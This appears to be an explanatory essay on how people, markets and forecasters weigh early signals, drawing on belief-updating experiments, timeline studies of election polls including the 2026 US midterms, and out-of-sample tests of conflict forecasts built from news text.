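A second experiment, with 32 undergraduates, addressed the objection that people can only err downwards when the right answer is close to 100%. Massey and Wu chose sequences that looked very different but had nearly the same right answer. For example, the correct probability of a switch is 41% after three reds followed by three blues from 60/40 urns with a 5% switch rate, and also after red, red, blue, red, blue, red from 80/20 urns with a 15% switch rate. Participants' answers were too high where signals were noisy and change was rare, and too low where signals were precise and change was common. This pattern mostly held for 29 of the 32 participants.

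In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball for 9 cents per correct guess. They should have predicted blue once the balls were more likely than not to be coming from the blue urn. In the noisiest and most stable condition, they first predicted blue when the probability of this was only 11% on average. In the most precise and least stable condition, they waited until it was 90%. The students also changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have, and were right 64% of the time, compared with 69% for the best strategy.

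So people underreacted overall when they stated a probability and overreacted overall when they predicted the next draw. Massey and Wu suggested that people making probability estimates stay too close to their previous answer. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people given the same signals underreacted when inferring the underlying state and overreacted when forecasting future outcomes. The version published in *Econometrica* in July 2026 attributes most of the gap to people using different shortcuts for the two questions. Most users of polls and risk scores want to forecast an outcome, so classic experiments on inference are a poor guide to how they react to early signals.

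Practice helps somewhat. In the first of the urn experiments, nearly all the learning took place in the first quarter of the session. Li, Massey and Wu (2013), in *Learning to detect change*, found that experience improved average performance across 12 environments but barely helped in some. How much people learned depended heavily on how consistent the feedback was. This is discouraging for anyone forecasting elections or wars, where feedback is slow and ambiguous.

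### Where overreaction turns into underreaction

For most of this literature's history, experiments used only fairly informative signals. A 2019 survey by Daniel Benjamin covered about 500 experimental treatments in which people saw signals pointing to one of two possibilities, and concluded that underreaction was by far the dominant error. In the treatments with a single signal, that signal was always at least 60% accurate, though many real signals are much weaker.

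*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) tested a wider range of signal accuracy, from barely above 50% to about 95%. A computer picked one of two decks at random, one with more diamonds and the other with more spades, and showed the participant a single card. The participant then gave the probability that the card came from each deck. The 500 participants, recruited online, were paid $3 each. Five of them also won bonuses of $10 or $100, and better answers raised the chance of the larger sum.

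Nearly everyone updated their beliefs in the right direction. On average, though, people treated very weak cards as more than twice as informative as they were and very strong ones as about two thirds as informative. The switch from overweighting to underweighting came at an accuracy of 64%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. The table shows what the fitted curve implies for a typical participant.

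| Accuracy of the card (the correct answer) | Answer implied by the fitted curve | Weight on the signal (1 is correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 53% | 1.6 |
| 55% | 56% | 1.3 |
| 64% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 76% | 0.8 |
| 95% | 88% | 0.7 |

The overreaction to any one weak signal is tiny in percentage points, but it can add up over many signals. Ten independent signals pointing the same way, each 52% accurate, justify a probability of 69%, but someone who gave each a weight of 1.6 would reach 78%. The overreaction probably adds up only when signals come one at a time, since participants reacted less to three cards shown together than to a single card as strong as the three combined.

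People probably overreact seriously only to early signals weaker than the one in the random-walk example, such as one day's movement in the polls several months before a vote. In that example, a positive reading a quarter of the way through had a likelihood ratio of 1.6, just below the turning point, and the fitted curve implies that people would overweight it by only about 5%.

The proposed explanation is that people know which way a signal points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they guess something in between, which is too high for weak signals and too low for strong ones. Consistent with this, the bias was larger among people with less practice, more erratic answers or lower scores on a short reasoning test. A 2024 repeat with 500 new participants also varied the starting probability and found a similar turning point, 68%.

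In an experiment closer to the problem of lead time, Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans for the probability that a team would win after each of a series of made or missed shots, and compared the answers with estimates from a calculator based on past professional games. A basket is a weak signal in the first quarter, when much can still happen, and a strong one late in the fourth. Fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the correct weight and fourth-quarter events less than two thirds of it, switching from overreaction to underreaction around the third quarter. They were also less sensitive to signal strength than the card players were, possibly because a basketball game is more complicated than a deck of cards. Like the forecasters who treated Canada's January polls as nearly decisive, they made too little allowance for the time left.

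The same error affects which information people pay for. In an experiment described in an earlier draft, Augenblick and colleagues let participants buy up to three cards before guessing the deck. Cards less than 57% accurate weren't worth their price, but most people bought at least one even when accuracy was 52.5%. When accuracy was 73%, buying all three was best, but 81% of people bought fewer. Curiosity may explain some of the unnecessary purchases, but it can't explain why people bought too few of the more accurate cards.

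Other researchers have since confirmed the basic pattern and found limits to it. In *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, Bastianello and Imas (2026) argue that how much a signal should move someone depends on several features of the situation, and that people pay limited attention to each. Neglecting one feature produces the basic pattern, but neglecting several can make people overreact to weak and strong signals alike. Their experiments support this. The 64% turning point is therefore best read as specific to card decks.

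### Testing forecasts when the right answer is unknown

Outside the laboratory, nobody can calculate the correct probability of an election result on a given day. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, devised a test that doesn't require that probability. They reason that a forecaster whose beliefs change should be learning something, and so should on average become more certain.

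Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability over time. Uncertainty is p(1−p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero once the outcome is known. For a sound forecaster, expected movement must equal the expected fall in uncertainty. Suppose p is today's probability and r is tomorrow's. In a sound forecast the average of r is p, so the expected squared change is the average of r² minus p². The expected fall in uncertainty is p(1−p) minus the average of r(1−r). Because the average of r is p, this also equals the average of r² minus p².

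A forecast that goes from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.4, 0.9 and finally 1 has a movement of 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.51, while its uncertainty falls by 0.25. This path alone doesn't show that the forecaster overreacted, because a sound forecaster will sometimes get a run of misleading news. But if hundreds of forecasts starting at 0.5 had an average movement of 0.51, the forecasters would be overreacting to something.

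The test can miss predictable errors. Suppose a forecast falls from 98% to zero in 49 steps of two points. Its movement is 49 × 0.0004, or 0.0196, which equals its initial uncertainty, 0.98 × 0.02. A collection of such forecasts would pass, even though anyone who noticed that they only ever fell could have made better ones. Passing the test is therefore weaker evidence of a good forecaster than failing it is of a bad one.

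Augenblick and colleagues applied the test to betting and financial markets, treating prices as probabilities. Their sports data covered about 260,000 events in five sports on the betting exchange Betfair between 2006 and 2014. In all five sports, prices moved too much early in the game and too little later. For basketball, the switch came around the end of the third quarter, close to when it came among the fans.

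They found the same pattern in options on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from 1996 to 2018. An option's value depends on where the index stands on a fixed date, its expiry, so option prices imply probabilities for different outcomes. Far from expiry, daily news reduced uncertainty by an amount statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the probabilities kept moving back and forth. Uncertainty did not begin to fall faster than the probabilities moved until about ten trading days before expiry.

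These are professional markets with real money at stake, which answers the objection that people are careless when the stakes are small. But the results are harder to interpret because prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, and errors other than overreaction, such as neglecting base rates, can raise movement. Adjusting for risk made little difference. In simulations of a simple game, traders who always overreacted or always underreacted didn't produce a switch from one to the other, but traders with the card players' biases did. The size of the error also varies across markets. If the markets were sound, average movement would rise by one unit for each unit of average fall in uncertainty. It rose by 0.81 to 0.95 units in the five sports and by about 0.7 in the options.

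### When the signal makes the outcome

In all these experiments, the signal had no effect on what it was about, as a card doesn't alter the deck it comes from. Early signs of popularity can affect later popularity, because people who see them may act on them. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts demonstrated this in 2006 with an experiment known as Music Lab.

Researchers built a website offering 48 songs by unknown bands, which visitors could listen to, rate and download for free. The 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a site for teenagers, were not paid. The website assigned some to an independent group that saw only the names of the songs and bands. It assigned each of the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, so any differences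 between the worlds came from chance and from people copying one another.

Showing the download counts made success more unequal and the winners harder to predict from one world to the next. Both effects were stronger when the site listed songs in order of popularity. The songs that the independent group ranked best rarely did badly and those it ranked worst rarely did well, but the others could finish almost anywhere. One song that ranked 26th in the independent group came first in one world and 40th in another.

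An early lead in such a market helps predict a song's final ranking in that world because it helped produce that ranking, but it is a much weaker guide to how the song would do if everything started again. Outcomes here are unpredictable mostly because of early luck, and a late shock has to overcome an advantage that has been growing.

In a later study with 12,207 participants, published in 2008, Salganik and Watts inverted the true popularity of the songs, so that the least popular appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became partly real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. People also downloaded less music overall. Unknown bands are close to an ideal case for this effect because listeners have little other information about them.

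### Odds that nobody knows

Participants in the urn experiments knew how often the urn switched and how the balls were split. Massey and Wu acknowledge that people in most real situations know neither. This makes the task harder, and it also removes the standard for calling a reaction too large or too small.

In the earlier example of three reds followed by three blues from 60/40 urns, the correct probability that a switch has happened depends on how often switches occur. It is 11% if the chance of a switch before each draw is 1%, 41% if the chance is 5%, and 84% if it is 20%. Someone who says 60% is overreacting at the first two rates and underreacting at the third. People disagree about this rate when a party has just changed its leader or a country has a new armed group. A forecaster who revises an estimate a lot after weak evidence may therefore be neglecting the system's stability, or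 may believe the system is less stable than others think.

These experiments also leave out the most damaging shocks. The lowest switch rate in the first urn experiment was 2% per draw, which gives an 18% chance of a switch over ten draws, and participants knew what the new urn would contain. None of the tasks included anything like an event that happens once in fifty years and has consequences nobody has anticipated. The experiments therefore can't show how people treat the rare, large shocks that determine how safe a 25-point lead is.

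The direction of the news was also obvious, since a diamond favours the deck with more diamonds and a basket favours the team that scored. When people are unsure which way a signal points, Augenblick and colleagues expect them to stay near their starting belief, which usually means underreacting. Trudeau's resignation was ambiguous in this way, because a new leader could have revived the Liberals or led them to a historic defeat, as Turner did in 1984 and Campbell did with the Progressive Conservatives in 1993.

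The payments in the urn experiments penalized missing a change as much as imagining one. Outside the laboratory, one error is usually worse than the other. A government that prepares for a war it thinks has a 10% chance of happening may seem to be overreacting when it is only applying the cost-loss rule. An observer who sees the preparations but doesn't know the government's estimate can't tell whether it is overreacting.

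## Polling archives: when polls begin to predict the vote

Election odds aren't set in advance like those in an urn experiment, so the only way to find out how well early polls predict the vote is to compare many old polls with the results that followed. Jennings and Wlezien (2015) explain in *Political Parties and the Timeline of Elections* that modeling one campaign at a time, with each day's support treated as the previous day's plus a new shock, rarely works. Pollsters often leave gaps of weeks or months, and the noise in a single poll is large compared with the real change from one day to the next.

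The political scientists Christopher Wlezien and Robert Erikson proposed a way round both problems in 2002, known as the timeline method. The analyst picks a day, such as 200 days before the vote, and takes the poll reading for that day from every past election. A regression then gives the line that best predicts the final votes from those readings:

vote = a + b × poll + error

The analyst repeats this for 199 days before the election, 198 days before, and so on up to election day. The slope b measures how much of a poll lead typically survives from a given day to the vote, and the size of the errors shows how precise a forecast from that day can be.

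Comparing across elections also makes polling noise much less of a problem. Jennings and Wlezien estimate that the variance of the vote across US presidential elections is at least 50 times the variance of the sampling error. Under the formula slope = V / (V + N), noise of that size would lower the slope only to 0.98. When the slope for an early day is far below that, most of the shortfall probably comes from leads that really faded.

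About 300 days before a US presidential election, the polls have virtually no relationship to the vote. The relationship takes shape by mid-April, about 200 days out, and strengthens from there. Erikson and Wlezien note in *The Timeline of Presidential Elections* (2012) that little changes between the summer party conventions and the last week of the campaign. By the end, the polls correlate 0.98 with the vote, an R² of 0.96.

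That last figure depends on which elections are included. *Markets vs. polls as election predictors* (Erikson and Wlezien, 2012) reports a correlation of only 0.91 (R² of 0.83) for final-week polls in the 19 elections from 1936 to 2008. The difference probably comes from the early years of polling, including 1948, when polls and betting markets both favoured the loser, Thomas Dewey.

According to the same article, raw polls often look worse than betting markets because a market price forecasts the election result, while a poll records how people would vote now, and poll leads tend to shrink before election day. Once Erikson and Wlezien discounted the leads by the amount they usually shrink, the polls predicted the result better than Iowa Electronic Markets prices more often than not.

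### How far ahead is far enough?

Jennings, Lewis-Beck and Wlezien (2020), in *Election Forecasting*, applied the timeline method to more than 26,000 polls from 338 elections in 44 countries between 1942 and 2014. They measured error in two ways. The mean absolute error is the average gap between a party's share in the unadjusted polls and its share of the vote. The root mean squared error, or RMSE, is the typical error of a regression that uses past elections to convert polls into votes.

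Their invented example compares the error of raw polls with the error of a regression on those polls. In one dataset, the vote equals the poll plus noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. In the other, the vote equals 25 plus half the poll, with noise of 2 points. The raw polls miss by 3.7 points on average in the first dataset and 8.1 in the second, while the regression misses by 4.6 points in the first and 1.7 in the second. A poll that is a bad forecast at face value can therefore become an excellent one if the forecaster knows to halve it and add 25.

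Jennings and colleagues measure the useful lead time by finding the earliest day after which the error is never statistically distinguishable from the error on the day before the vote. They then repeat the search, tolerating a little more error. The table gives the results for the regression, in days before the vote.

| Extra error accepted | US presidential elections | Presidential elections, all countries | Legislative elections, all countries |
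|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 30 | 19 |
| 0.5 points | 86 | 48 | 139 |
| 1 point | over 200 | 86 | over 200 |

A regression on US presidential polls is about as good 48 days before the election as on its eve. For raw polls, the equivalent lead time is only 6 days. Jennings and colleagues found that each extra month of lead time reduces accuracy by less than a third of a point, compared with their initial benchmark of a full point.

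However, polls have substantial error even on the eve of an election. In US presidential elections, the error is about 3 points of one candidate's share, or roughly 6 points of the margin between two candidates. An earlier poll that is nearly as accurate as a final poll therefore isn't accurate enough to call a close race.

The lead times probably make early polls look better than they are. With few elections, the margins of error are wide, so a difference between day 48 and the eve of the vote is easier to miss. This seems to have affected the results. With no extra error, the lead time for all elections together is 16 days, shorter than for presidential or legislative elections alone. The combined figure should fall between the other two, and the most likely reason it doesn't is that more data make small differences easier to detect.

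Filling in missing polls has a similar effect. About 90% of the last 200 days of a campaign have no polls. Jennings and colleagues fill each gap by drawing a line between the previous poll and the next one, so a reading for 150 days before the election can include a poll from 120 days before, which no forecaster had at the time. The regression also gives each party its own baseline, estimated from the whole record, so some of its accuracy at 200 days comes from parties' tendency to get their usual share of the vote rather than from the polls.

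Jennings and colleagues checked their method on five elections from 2015 to 2017. Waiting from the recommended day (6 to 18 days before the vote, using raw polls) until election eve reduced the error by an average of 0.6 points. In the 2016 US presidential race, waiting increased the error from 2.2 points to 2.8. The 2017 British election was the hardest case because Labour rose nearly 20 points in the polls during the campaign. The January 2025 forecasts of a Conservative win in Canada, which proved wrong, were made 112 days before the vote, within the 139 days for legislative elections, so the average is of little help in exceptional cases.

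### Why party systems settle earlier

Months before a presidential election, many voters know little about the candidates and may not know who they will be. In a parliamentary system, voters mostly choose between parties they have known for years, and many feel attached to one. Jennings and colleagues therefore expected opinion to settle earlier where parties matter more, and their results fit. On raw polls, with an extra half point of error, the lead time is 52 days for legislative elections in parliamentary systems and 16 days for legislative elections in presidential systems. With an extra point, the lead times are 170 days and 60 days.

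The only presidential systems with legislative polls in the data are the United States and South Korea, and the South Korean polls cover a single election cycle. The comparison is therefore close to one between the US House of Representatives and parliaments in other countries.

Comparing parties with one another gives better evidence. Jennings and Wlezien studied 236 parties in 31 countries and found that support for older and smaller parties settles early and stays very stable. Loyalty to a party takes time to form, which would explain the effect of age. Once they allowed for a party's size, it mattered much less whether it was a broad "catch-all" party or a niche one. Canada's New Democrats, whose support collapsed in early 2025, were an exception to this stability. Where only the leading candidate in a district wins, a small party's supporters have a reason to switch late. That pressure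 is weaker in countries with proportional representation, where preferences are mostly more settled from early in the cycle.

### Do campaign shocks last?

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether campaign polls follow a random walk or return to a level set by fundamentals such as partisanship and the economy. The timeline results fit poorly with the simplest version of either view.

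By 300 days before a US presidential election, about four fifths of the four-year cycle is over. If shocks of equal size arrived throughout the cycle and all of them lasted, polls at that point would predict the vote with an R² of about 0.8. The actual R² is close to zero. Either almost all the shocks that matter arrive in the election year, or much of what polls measure a year ahead fades. But polls improve for months, whereas they would improve only at the very end if every shock faded within days. Jennings and Wlezien conclude that much of the movement is short-lived but that a substantial part lasts until the vote.

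In 1993, Andrew Gelman and Gary King tried to explain why polls move so much when election results are so predictable. According to Kaplan and colleagues, Gelman and King argued that voters learn during a campaign and end up close to their "enlightened preference", the choice that a well-informed person with their background and views would make. In the 1988 presidential campaign, a voter's race and ideology became better predictors of the vote as it went on, while gender and region became worse ones. But the campaign could have caused this by persuading voters to care more about race and ideology, which would mean it changed their minds instead of reminding them what they already thought.

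Kaplan and colleagues designed their study to answer this objection. They used a survey taken shortly before one presidential election to estimate how strongly party identification, ideology, race, gender, age, education, income, region and religiosity predicted the vote. They then applied the resulting weights to people interviewed during the next campaign. Because the weights came from four years earlier, the new campaign could not have altered them.

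Kaplan and colleagues used interviews from the National Annenberg Election Surveys with 26,931 people in 2000, 35,698 in 2004 and 23,841 in 2008, all conducted between the end of March and election day. They divided the interviews into snapshots of about 600 people. If the old weights applied perfectly to the new campaign, the coefficient on their prediction would be 1. It rose from 0.67 to 0.79 in 2000, from 0.81 to 0.98 in 2004 and from 0.70 to 0.95 in 2008. The share of voters the model classified correctly rose by only 2 to 5 points, but they note that this is often as large as the persuasion effects other researchers find in campaigns.

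This is good evidence that campaigns bring people back to their usual side. It is weaker evidence that the national margin returns to a predictable level, since Republicans and Democrats could both return to their usual sides and the margin could still end up almost anywhere. The regression absorbs such national shifts with a separate term for each snapshot. The study also does not test the role of the economy, because the surveys lacked consistent questions about it.

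Even so, the results support the lesson of Michael Dukakis's lost lead in 1988, that early polls can predict the vote poorly even when other early facts predict it well.

### Swings in who answers

Some movement in polls comes from changes in who answers them rather than in opinion. In *The Mythical Swing Voter* (2016), Gelman, Goel and colleagues surveyed 83,283 people repeatedly on the Xbox gaming platform during the last 45 days of the 2012 presidential campaign. Conventional polls showed Barack Obama's support dropping sharply after a poor first debate, but the Xbox responses suggested that his supporters had mostly become less willing to answer surveys for a while. After adjusting for party identification and past votes, Gelman and colleagues found that support for both candidates had been nearly constant. They raised the possibility that decades of reported swings, including the "bounce"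 after party conventions, were mostly artefacts of this kind.

Averaging polls doesn't remove such an error, because every pollster is calling the same discouraged supporters in the same week. The error also complicates the argument about campaign shocks, because when a lead fades, voters may have returned to their predispositions, or one side's supporters may have started answering the phone again.

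Pollsters can reduce these phantom swings by weighting their samples to match how people voted last time. This works only if they also know who will vote this time, and many got that wrong in the 2026 US midterms.

### The US midterms of November 2026

In midterm elections, held halfway through a president's term, the standard poll question is the generic ballot, which asks people which party's House candidate they will back. According to Jennings and Wlezien, generic-ballot polls are more informative than presidential polls early in the election year and less informative at the end.

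Forecasters can predict a good deal about a midterm before seeing any polls. Abramowitz reports in *Generic Ballot Model Gives Democrats Strong Chance to Take Back House* that the president's party lost House seats in 18 of the 20 midterms from 1946 to 2022, by about 25 seats on average. *Balancing, Generic Polls and Midterm Congressional Elections* (Bafumi, Erikson and Wlezien, 2010) found that polls early in a midterm year point to a normal result, and that voters then almost always move towards the party out of the White House. Because presidents did not generally become less popular over those months, Bafumi and his colleagues attribute the shift to voters who want to balance the president's power.

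Polls still add to what the president's party alone predicts. The regression by Bafumi and colleagues, described in *Survey Statistics*, predicts the vote from both the president's party and the generic ballot. In *Bob Erikson on the 2018 Midterms*, Erikson turned the historical pattern into a rule of thumb that halves the margin in mid-spring polls and adds four points for the party out of power. The halving is the slope on the poll margin, and the four points are that party's historical advantage regardless of the polls.

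For 2026, all the early signals favoured the Democrats. Sabato's Crystal Ball's *2026 House* notes that history made them favourites to win the House as soon as Donald Trump won the presidency in 2024. In April 2025, Abramowitz calculated that the Republicans would lose about 13 seats even if the parties were tied on the generic ballot, plus about 2.6 seats for every point of Democratic lead. The Democrats then led by 1.5 points, which implies about 17 Republican losses. According to Political Wire's *18 House Races Shift Towards the Democrats* (2026), the Cook Political Report, a newsletter that rates each race, said in January 2026 that the president's unpopularity, special elections and the generic ballot all favoured the Democrats. These signals all partly reflect the same public mood, so they are not independent.

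By April, Republicans trailed by five to six points, according to Cook, quoted in Political Wire's *Five More House Races Move Towards Democrats* (2026). Under Erikson's rule, that lead implies a Democratic win of about 7 points. On 3 August, *Election forecast* (2026), from the polling site FiftyPlusOne, forecast the same margin, plus or minus 5 points. Brookings' *Democrats on track to outperform 2026 House forecasts* (2026) also used Trump's approval rating, in the mid to high 30s, and predicted a gain of 25 to 30 seats. Two weeks before the vote, Cook expected a gain of only 10 to 20, according to News From The States' *With 2 weeks until midterms, analysts say Dems still on track* (2026). The table adds predicted gains to the 215 seats Democrats won in 2024.

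| Date | Days before the vote | Democratic lead in the House vote | Democratic seats forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | 559 | 1.5 (polls) | about 232 |
| 7 April 2026 | 210 | 5 to 6 (polls) | none |
| 3 August 2026 | 92 | 7, plus or minus 5 (forecast) | 230 (211 to 253) |
| 8 September 2026 | 56 | 6 (polls) | 240 to 245 |
| 19 October 2026 | 15 | not given | 225 to 235 |
| Last three weeks | 0 to 21 | about 9 (polls) | none |
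| Result | 0 | 14.2 | 260, with two races uncalled |

The seat count is as of 4 December and comes from Lee (2026), *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*. The 14.2-point lead in the national vote is as of 2 December and comes from Political Wire's *Democrats’ National Lead Keeps Growing* (2026). When the lead was still 13.5 points, Cook called it the largest margin for either party since 1974, according to Political Wire's *Democrats Beat Republicans by 13.5% in House Vote* (2026).

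Early signals therefore got the direction right but greatly underestimated the size. The forecasts in the table also improved little as the election approached. Abramowitz's formula, using polls from 18 months before the election, gives nearly the same number of seats as FiftyPlusOne's far more elaborate model did at 92 days. Cook's forecast at 15 days was further from the result than Brookings' at 56 days. Cook rated districts one by one, and the Brookings article argued that such ratings give national trends too little weight. In July, the blogger smotus's *Democrats are still likely to flip the House, but it's close* had found the same gap between district ratings, which implied about 217 Democratic seats, and the generic ballot, which implied a gain of one to two dozen.

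Abramowitz's model implied that Democrats would gain about five Senate seats even with a tied generic ballot. He doubted this because most of the seats were in states Trump had won easily, and he thought a gain that size would take a lead of close to 10 points. The actual lead was larger, and Democrats gained at least seven seats.

FiftyPlusOne's range of 211 to 253 House seats was too narrow to include the outcome of 260. The modellers also ran the same model on data from August 2018, when the Democrats had the same polling lead. The median forecast was the same, but the range was 201 to 264, which would have included 260. They explained that the 2026 range was tighter partly because voters had become more polarized. One miss can't show that narrowing the range was a mistake, but it is the kind of error to expect when a model treats recent calm as permanent.

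Forecasts of who would win did much better. In May, The Economist's model gave the Democrats a nine-in-ten chance of taking the House, while the prediction market Polymarket put it at 78% (Grayzel, *A Very Sound Midterm Forecast*). On election eve, eight forecasters and markets put the chance between 84% and 98% (Morris 2026, *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*).

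Morris, evaluating his own FiftyPlusOne model, points out that it beat the prediction market Kalshi on all 95 days from 1 August. The 95 days amount to one result, because when the favourite wins, the forecaster most confident in it scores best every day.

### Late shock or bad measurement?

Of the eight points between August's polls and the result, about three came from a change in the polls, and the other five were the gap between the final polls and the vote. Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic that put the final Silver Bulletin average at nine points as well, so the gap doesn't depend on the choice of average.

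Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, attributes most of this gap to turnout. His own poll weighted all adults to match the 2024 result, a narrow Trump win. Among those who said they would definitely vote in 2026, Kamala Harris had beaten Trump by 5.2 points, and a large survey of actual voters found a margin of about 5 points. These definite voters favoured the Democrats by 15.2 points in September and October. He argues that the samples were sound and that pollsters' models for identifying likely voters were wrong, especially those that relied most on past voting.

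If Morris is right, most of the final miss was already visible in the data weeks earlier and did not come from a late shock. Pew Research Center, quoted in Political Wire's *A First Look at How the Polls Did* (2026), likewise found that polls had consistently shown Democrats to be more engaged and likelier to vote. But Morris chose the "definitely vote" group after seeing the result, and the same choice might have produced a miss in a year with low Democratic enthusiasm. He also acknowledges that his test would not detect Trump voters who had switched to the Democrats and avoided surveys.

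Polling errors were larger in individual races. *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) compares final polling averages with the count on the day after the vote. In the Texas Senate race, the Democrat led by 2.6 points in the polls and by 12.1 in the count. The polls also showed Republicans ahead in the Texas governor and South Carolina Senate races, and both lost.

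How unusual the polling miss was depends on the measure. Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, reached that conclusion the day after the vote. Morris, with more of the count complete, ranks the 2026 miss fourth largest since 1998, behind 2020, 1998 and 2016. He finds an average miss of 3.5 points across the generic ballot and individual races, compared with a typical 2.8. The direction of the miss surprised people. Polls underestimated the Democrats overall for the first time since 2012, and voters who had adjusted for the errors of 2016 and 2024 moved their expectations the wrong way.

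### What archives cannot show

The 338 elections in the data of Jennings and colleagues are spread very unevenly across countries. Polls go back to the early 1940s for Australia, Britain, Canada and the US House, but the archive holds only one election each for Colombia, Paraguay and the Philippines. There were only 16 US presidential elections from 1952 to 2012. If a certain kind of late reversal had a 2% chance of happening in any election, there would be a 72% chance of seeing none in 16 (0.98^16). Pooling countries gives enough cases to find such events, but only by assuming that shocks in Denmark resemble shocks in Peru.

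Pooling also exaggerates the amount of evidence, because parties in the same election aren't independent. If one gains five points, the others together lose five. Jennings and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't account for this.

The surviving polls are not a random sample either. Pollsters do the most polling when elections are competitive, important or soon. To compare lead times across countries, Jennings and colleagues kept only cases with poll readings over the full 200 days, which excludes contests that nobody polled that early. A presidential poll can also be compared with the vote only if it named the candidates who eventually stood. Surveys from early 2024 that matched Joe Biden with Trump cannot be compared with a result, because Biden withdrew in July. Replacing a candidate is among the largest late shocks, and in presidential races the method excludes the early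 polls that the replacement made worthless.

People also tend to remember the early polls that turned out to be right. Marist Poll's *A Look to the 2026 Midterms, November 2025* (2025) showed the Democrats 14 points ahead among registered voters a year before they won by 14. Five months after the poll, they led by only five or six points, and nobody in 2025 could have known that the 14-point poll would match the result.

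## Conflict forecasts tested against later events

Most countries get through most years without a war, so conflict forecasters have few events to learn from, and anyone who forecasts peace for every country will be right about nearly all of them. An early signal is useful only if it identifies the few places where war will occur.

Researchers test conflict forecasts out of sample. They fit a model to data up to a certain date, use it to forecast a later period, and compare the forecasts with what happened. A close fit to past data is weak evidence that a model can forecast, because a flexible model can also fit coincidences. For example, it might learn that wars start in countries with exactly the population Rwanda had in 1994, which would not help it predict other wars.

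Later information can also leak into a test. Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, point out that many economic and political datasets change retrospectively. A model tested on today's version of the 2008 figures may use information that nobody had in 2008.

### The first outbreak is the hard one

Mueller and Rauh forecast outbreaks of violence in about 190 countries from more than 4 million news articles. They summarized the articles with a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, such as "troop", "army" and "deploy". For each country and month, this gave the share of news on each of 30 topics, such as terrorism, trade or politics.

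These shares go into a random forest, along with three counts of the months since violence last reached certain levels. A single decision tree sorts cases by a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the last battle death was more than 20 months ago, and gives the share of similar past cases in which violence followed. The forest averages 400 trees, each built from a different random sample, so chance errors in individual trees tend to cancel out. Mueller and Rauh first forecast February 2005, then added a month of data, re-estimated the topics and the forest, and forecast the next month, repeating this until August 2020.

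Mueller and Rauh count an outbreak whenever a country has at least one battle-related death after a month without any. Right after fighting stops, the risk that it resumes is close to 40%. The monthly risk falls to about 0.5% after two quiet years and 0.2% after ten. Almost 90% of outbreaks come within two years of the previous conflict, though the definition inflates that figure because a war that pauses for a month counts as a new outbreak when it resumes. Policymakers already know that a country just out of war may slide back, so Mueller and Rauh concentrate on what they call the hard problem, predicting outbreaks in countries with no battle deaths for at least ten years.

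The table shows their results as AUC scores. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen month before an outbreak than to a randomly chosen month before continued peace. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Information in the model | All outbreaks | Outbreaks after ten or more years of peace |
|---|---|---|
| News text | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| History of violence | 0.92 | 0.53 |
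| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Across all cases, forecasts based on three measures of past violence do as well as forecasts that also use news text. In long-peaceful countries, those measures predict no better than chance, and all the predictive power comes from the text. The overall result doesn't show the value of the news because most cases are relapses into conflict.

Before outbreaks of conflict in long-peaceful countries, newspapers wrote almost twice as much about terrorism as in other months and less about trade, transport and the economy. The drop in coverage of those subjects is part of the signal. Adding infant mortality, political institutions, neighbouring conflicts or the prices of 60 commodities did not consistently improve the forecasts, even though economists have found that commodity prices affect conflict. A factor that causes conflict can still be a poor early signal if most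 countries exposed to it stay at peace.

The 0.79 is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.71 to 0.86) and probably slightly too high, because Mueller and Rauh tried several algorithms and found that the random forest did best in the same test they use to report its accuracy. Other methods also did well, so the bias is probably small. Accuracy in the hard cases falls to 0.73 for predicting an outbreak within the next year instead of the next month.

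### Twelve warnings for every war

A model that ranks countries well can still produce mostly false alarms. Mueller and Rauh (2016), in *Why we fail to prevent civil wars*, describe an earlier model that used nearly 700,000 articles to forecast, a year ahead, the start of civil wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. It could catch almost 90% of them at the price of a false alarm in 20% of peaceful cases. Civil wars start in roughly 2% of country-years, so 1,000 country-years would look like this:

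| | Civil war starts | No civil war starts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18 | 196 | 214 |
| No warning | 2 | 784 | 786 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 214 warnings (8.4%) come true. That is about 12 warnings for each war caught, the figure that Mueller and Rauh give. The 20% is the share of peaceful cases that get a warning. The column describes it as the share of warnings that turn out wrong, but that share is 92%.

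A country with a warning is still about 33 times as likely to have a civil war as one without (8.4% against 0.25%). Most warnings are false alarms because civil wars are rare. If civil wars started in 20% of country-years, 53% of the same model's warnings would come true. Fewer than 1% would at the 0.2% monthly risk of a long-peaceful country.

Some of the 90% also comes from easier cases. One input to the model is whether a country already has an armed conflict with at least 25 battle deaths, so many of the civil wars it caught were probably small conflicts that grew.

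Mueller and Rauh argue that waiting until a war has started, which tempts governments because it reduces false alarms, gains less than it seems to. They estimate that waiting cuts the number of interventions needed per success from five to three, if interventions work equally well before and during a war. But they expect prevention to be much harder once fighting has begun. If an intervention during a war succeeds less than 60% as often as one beforehand, acting early achieves more per attempt, despite the extra false alarms.

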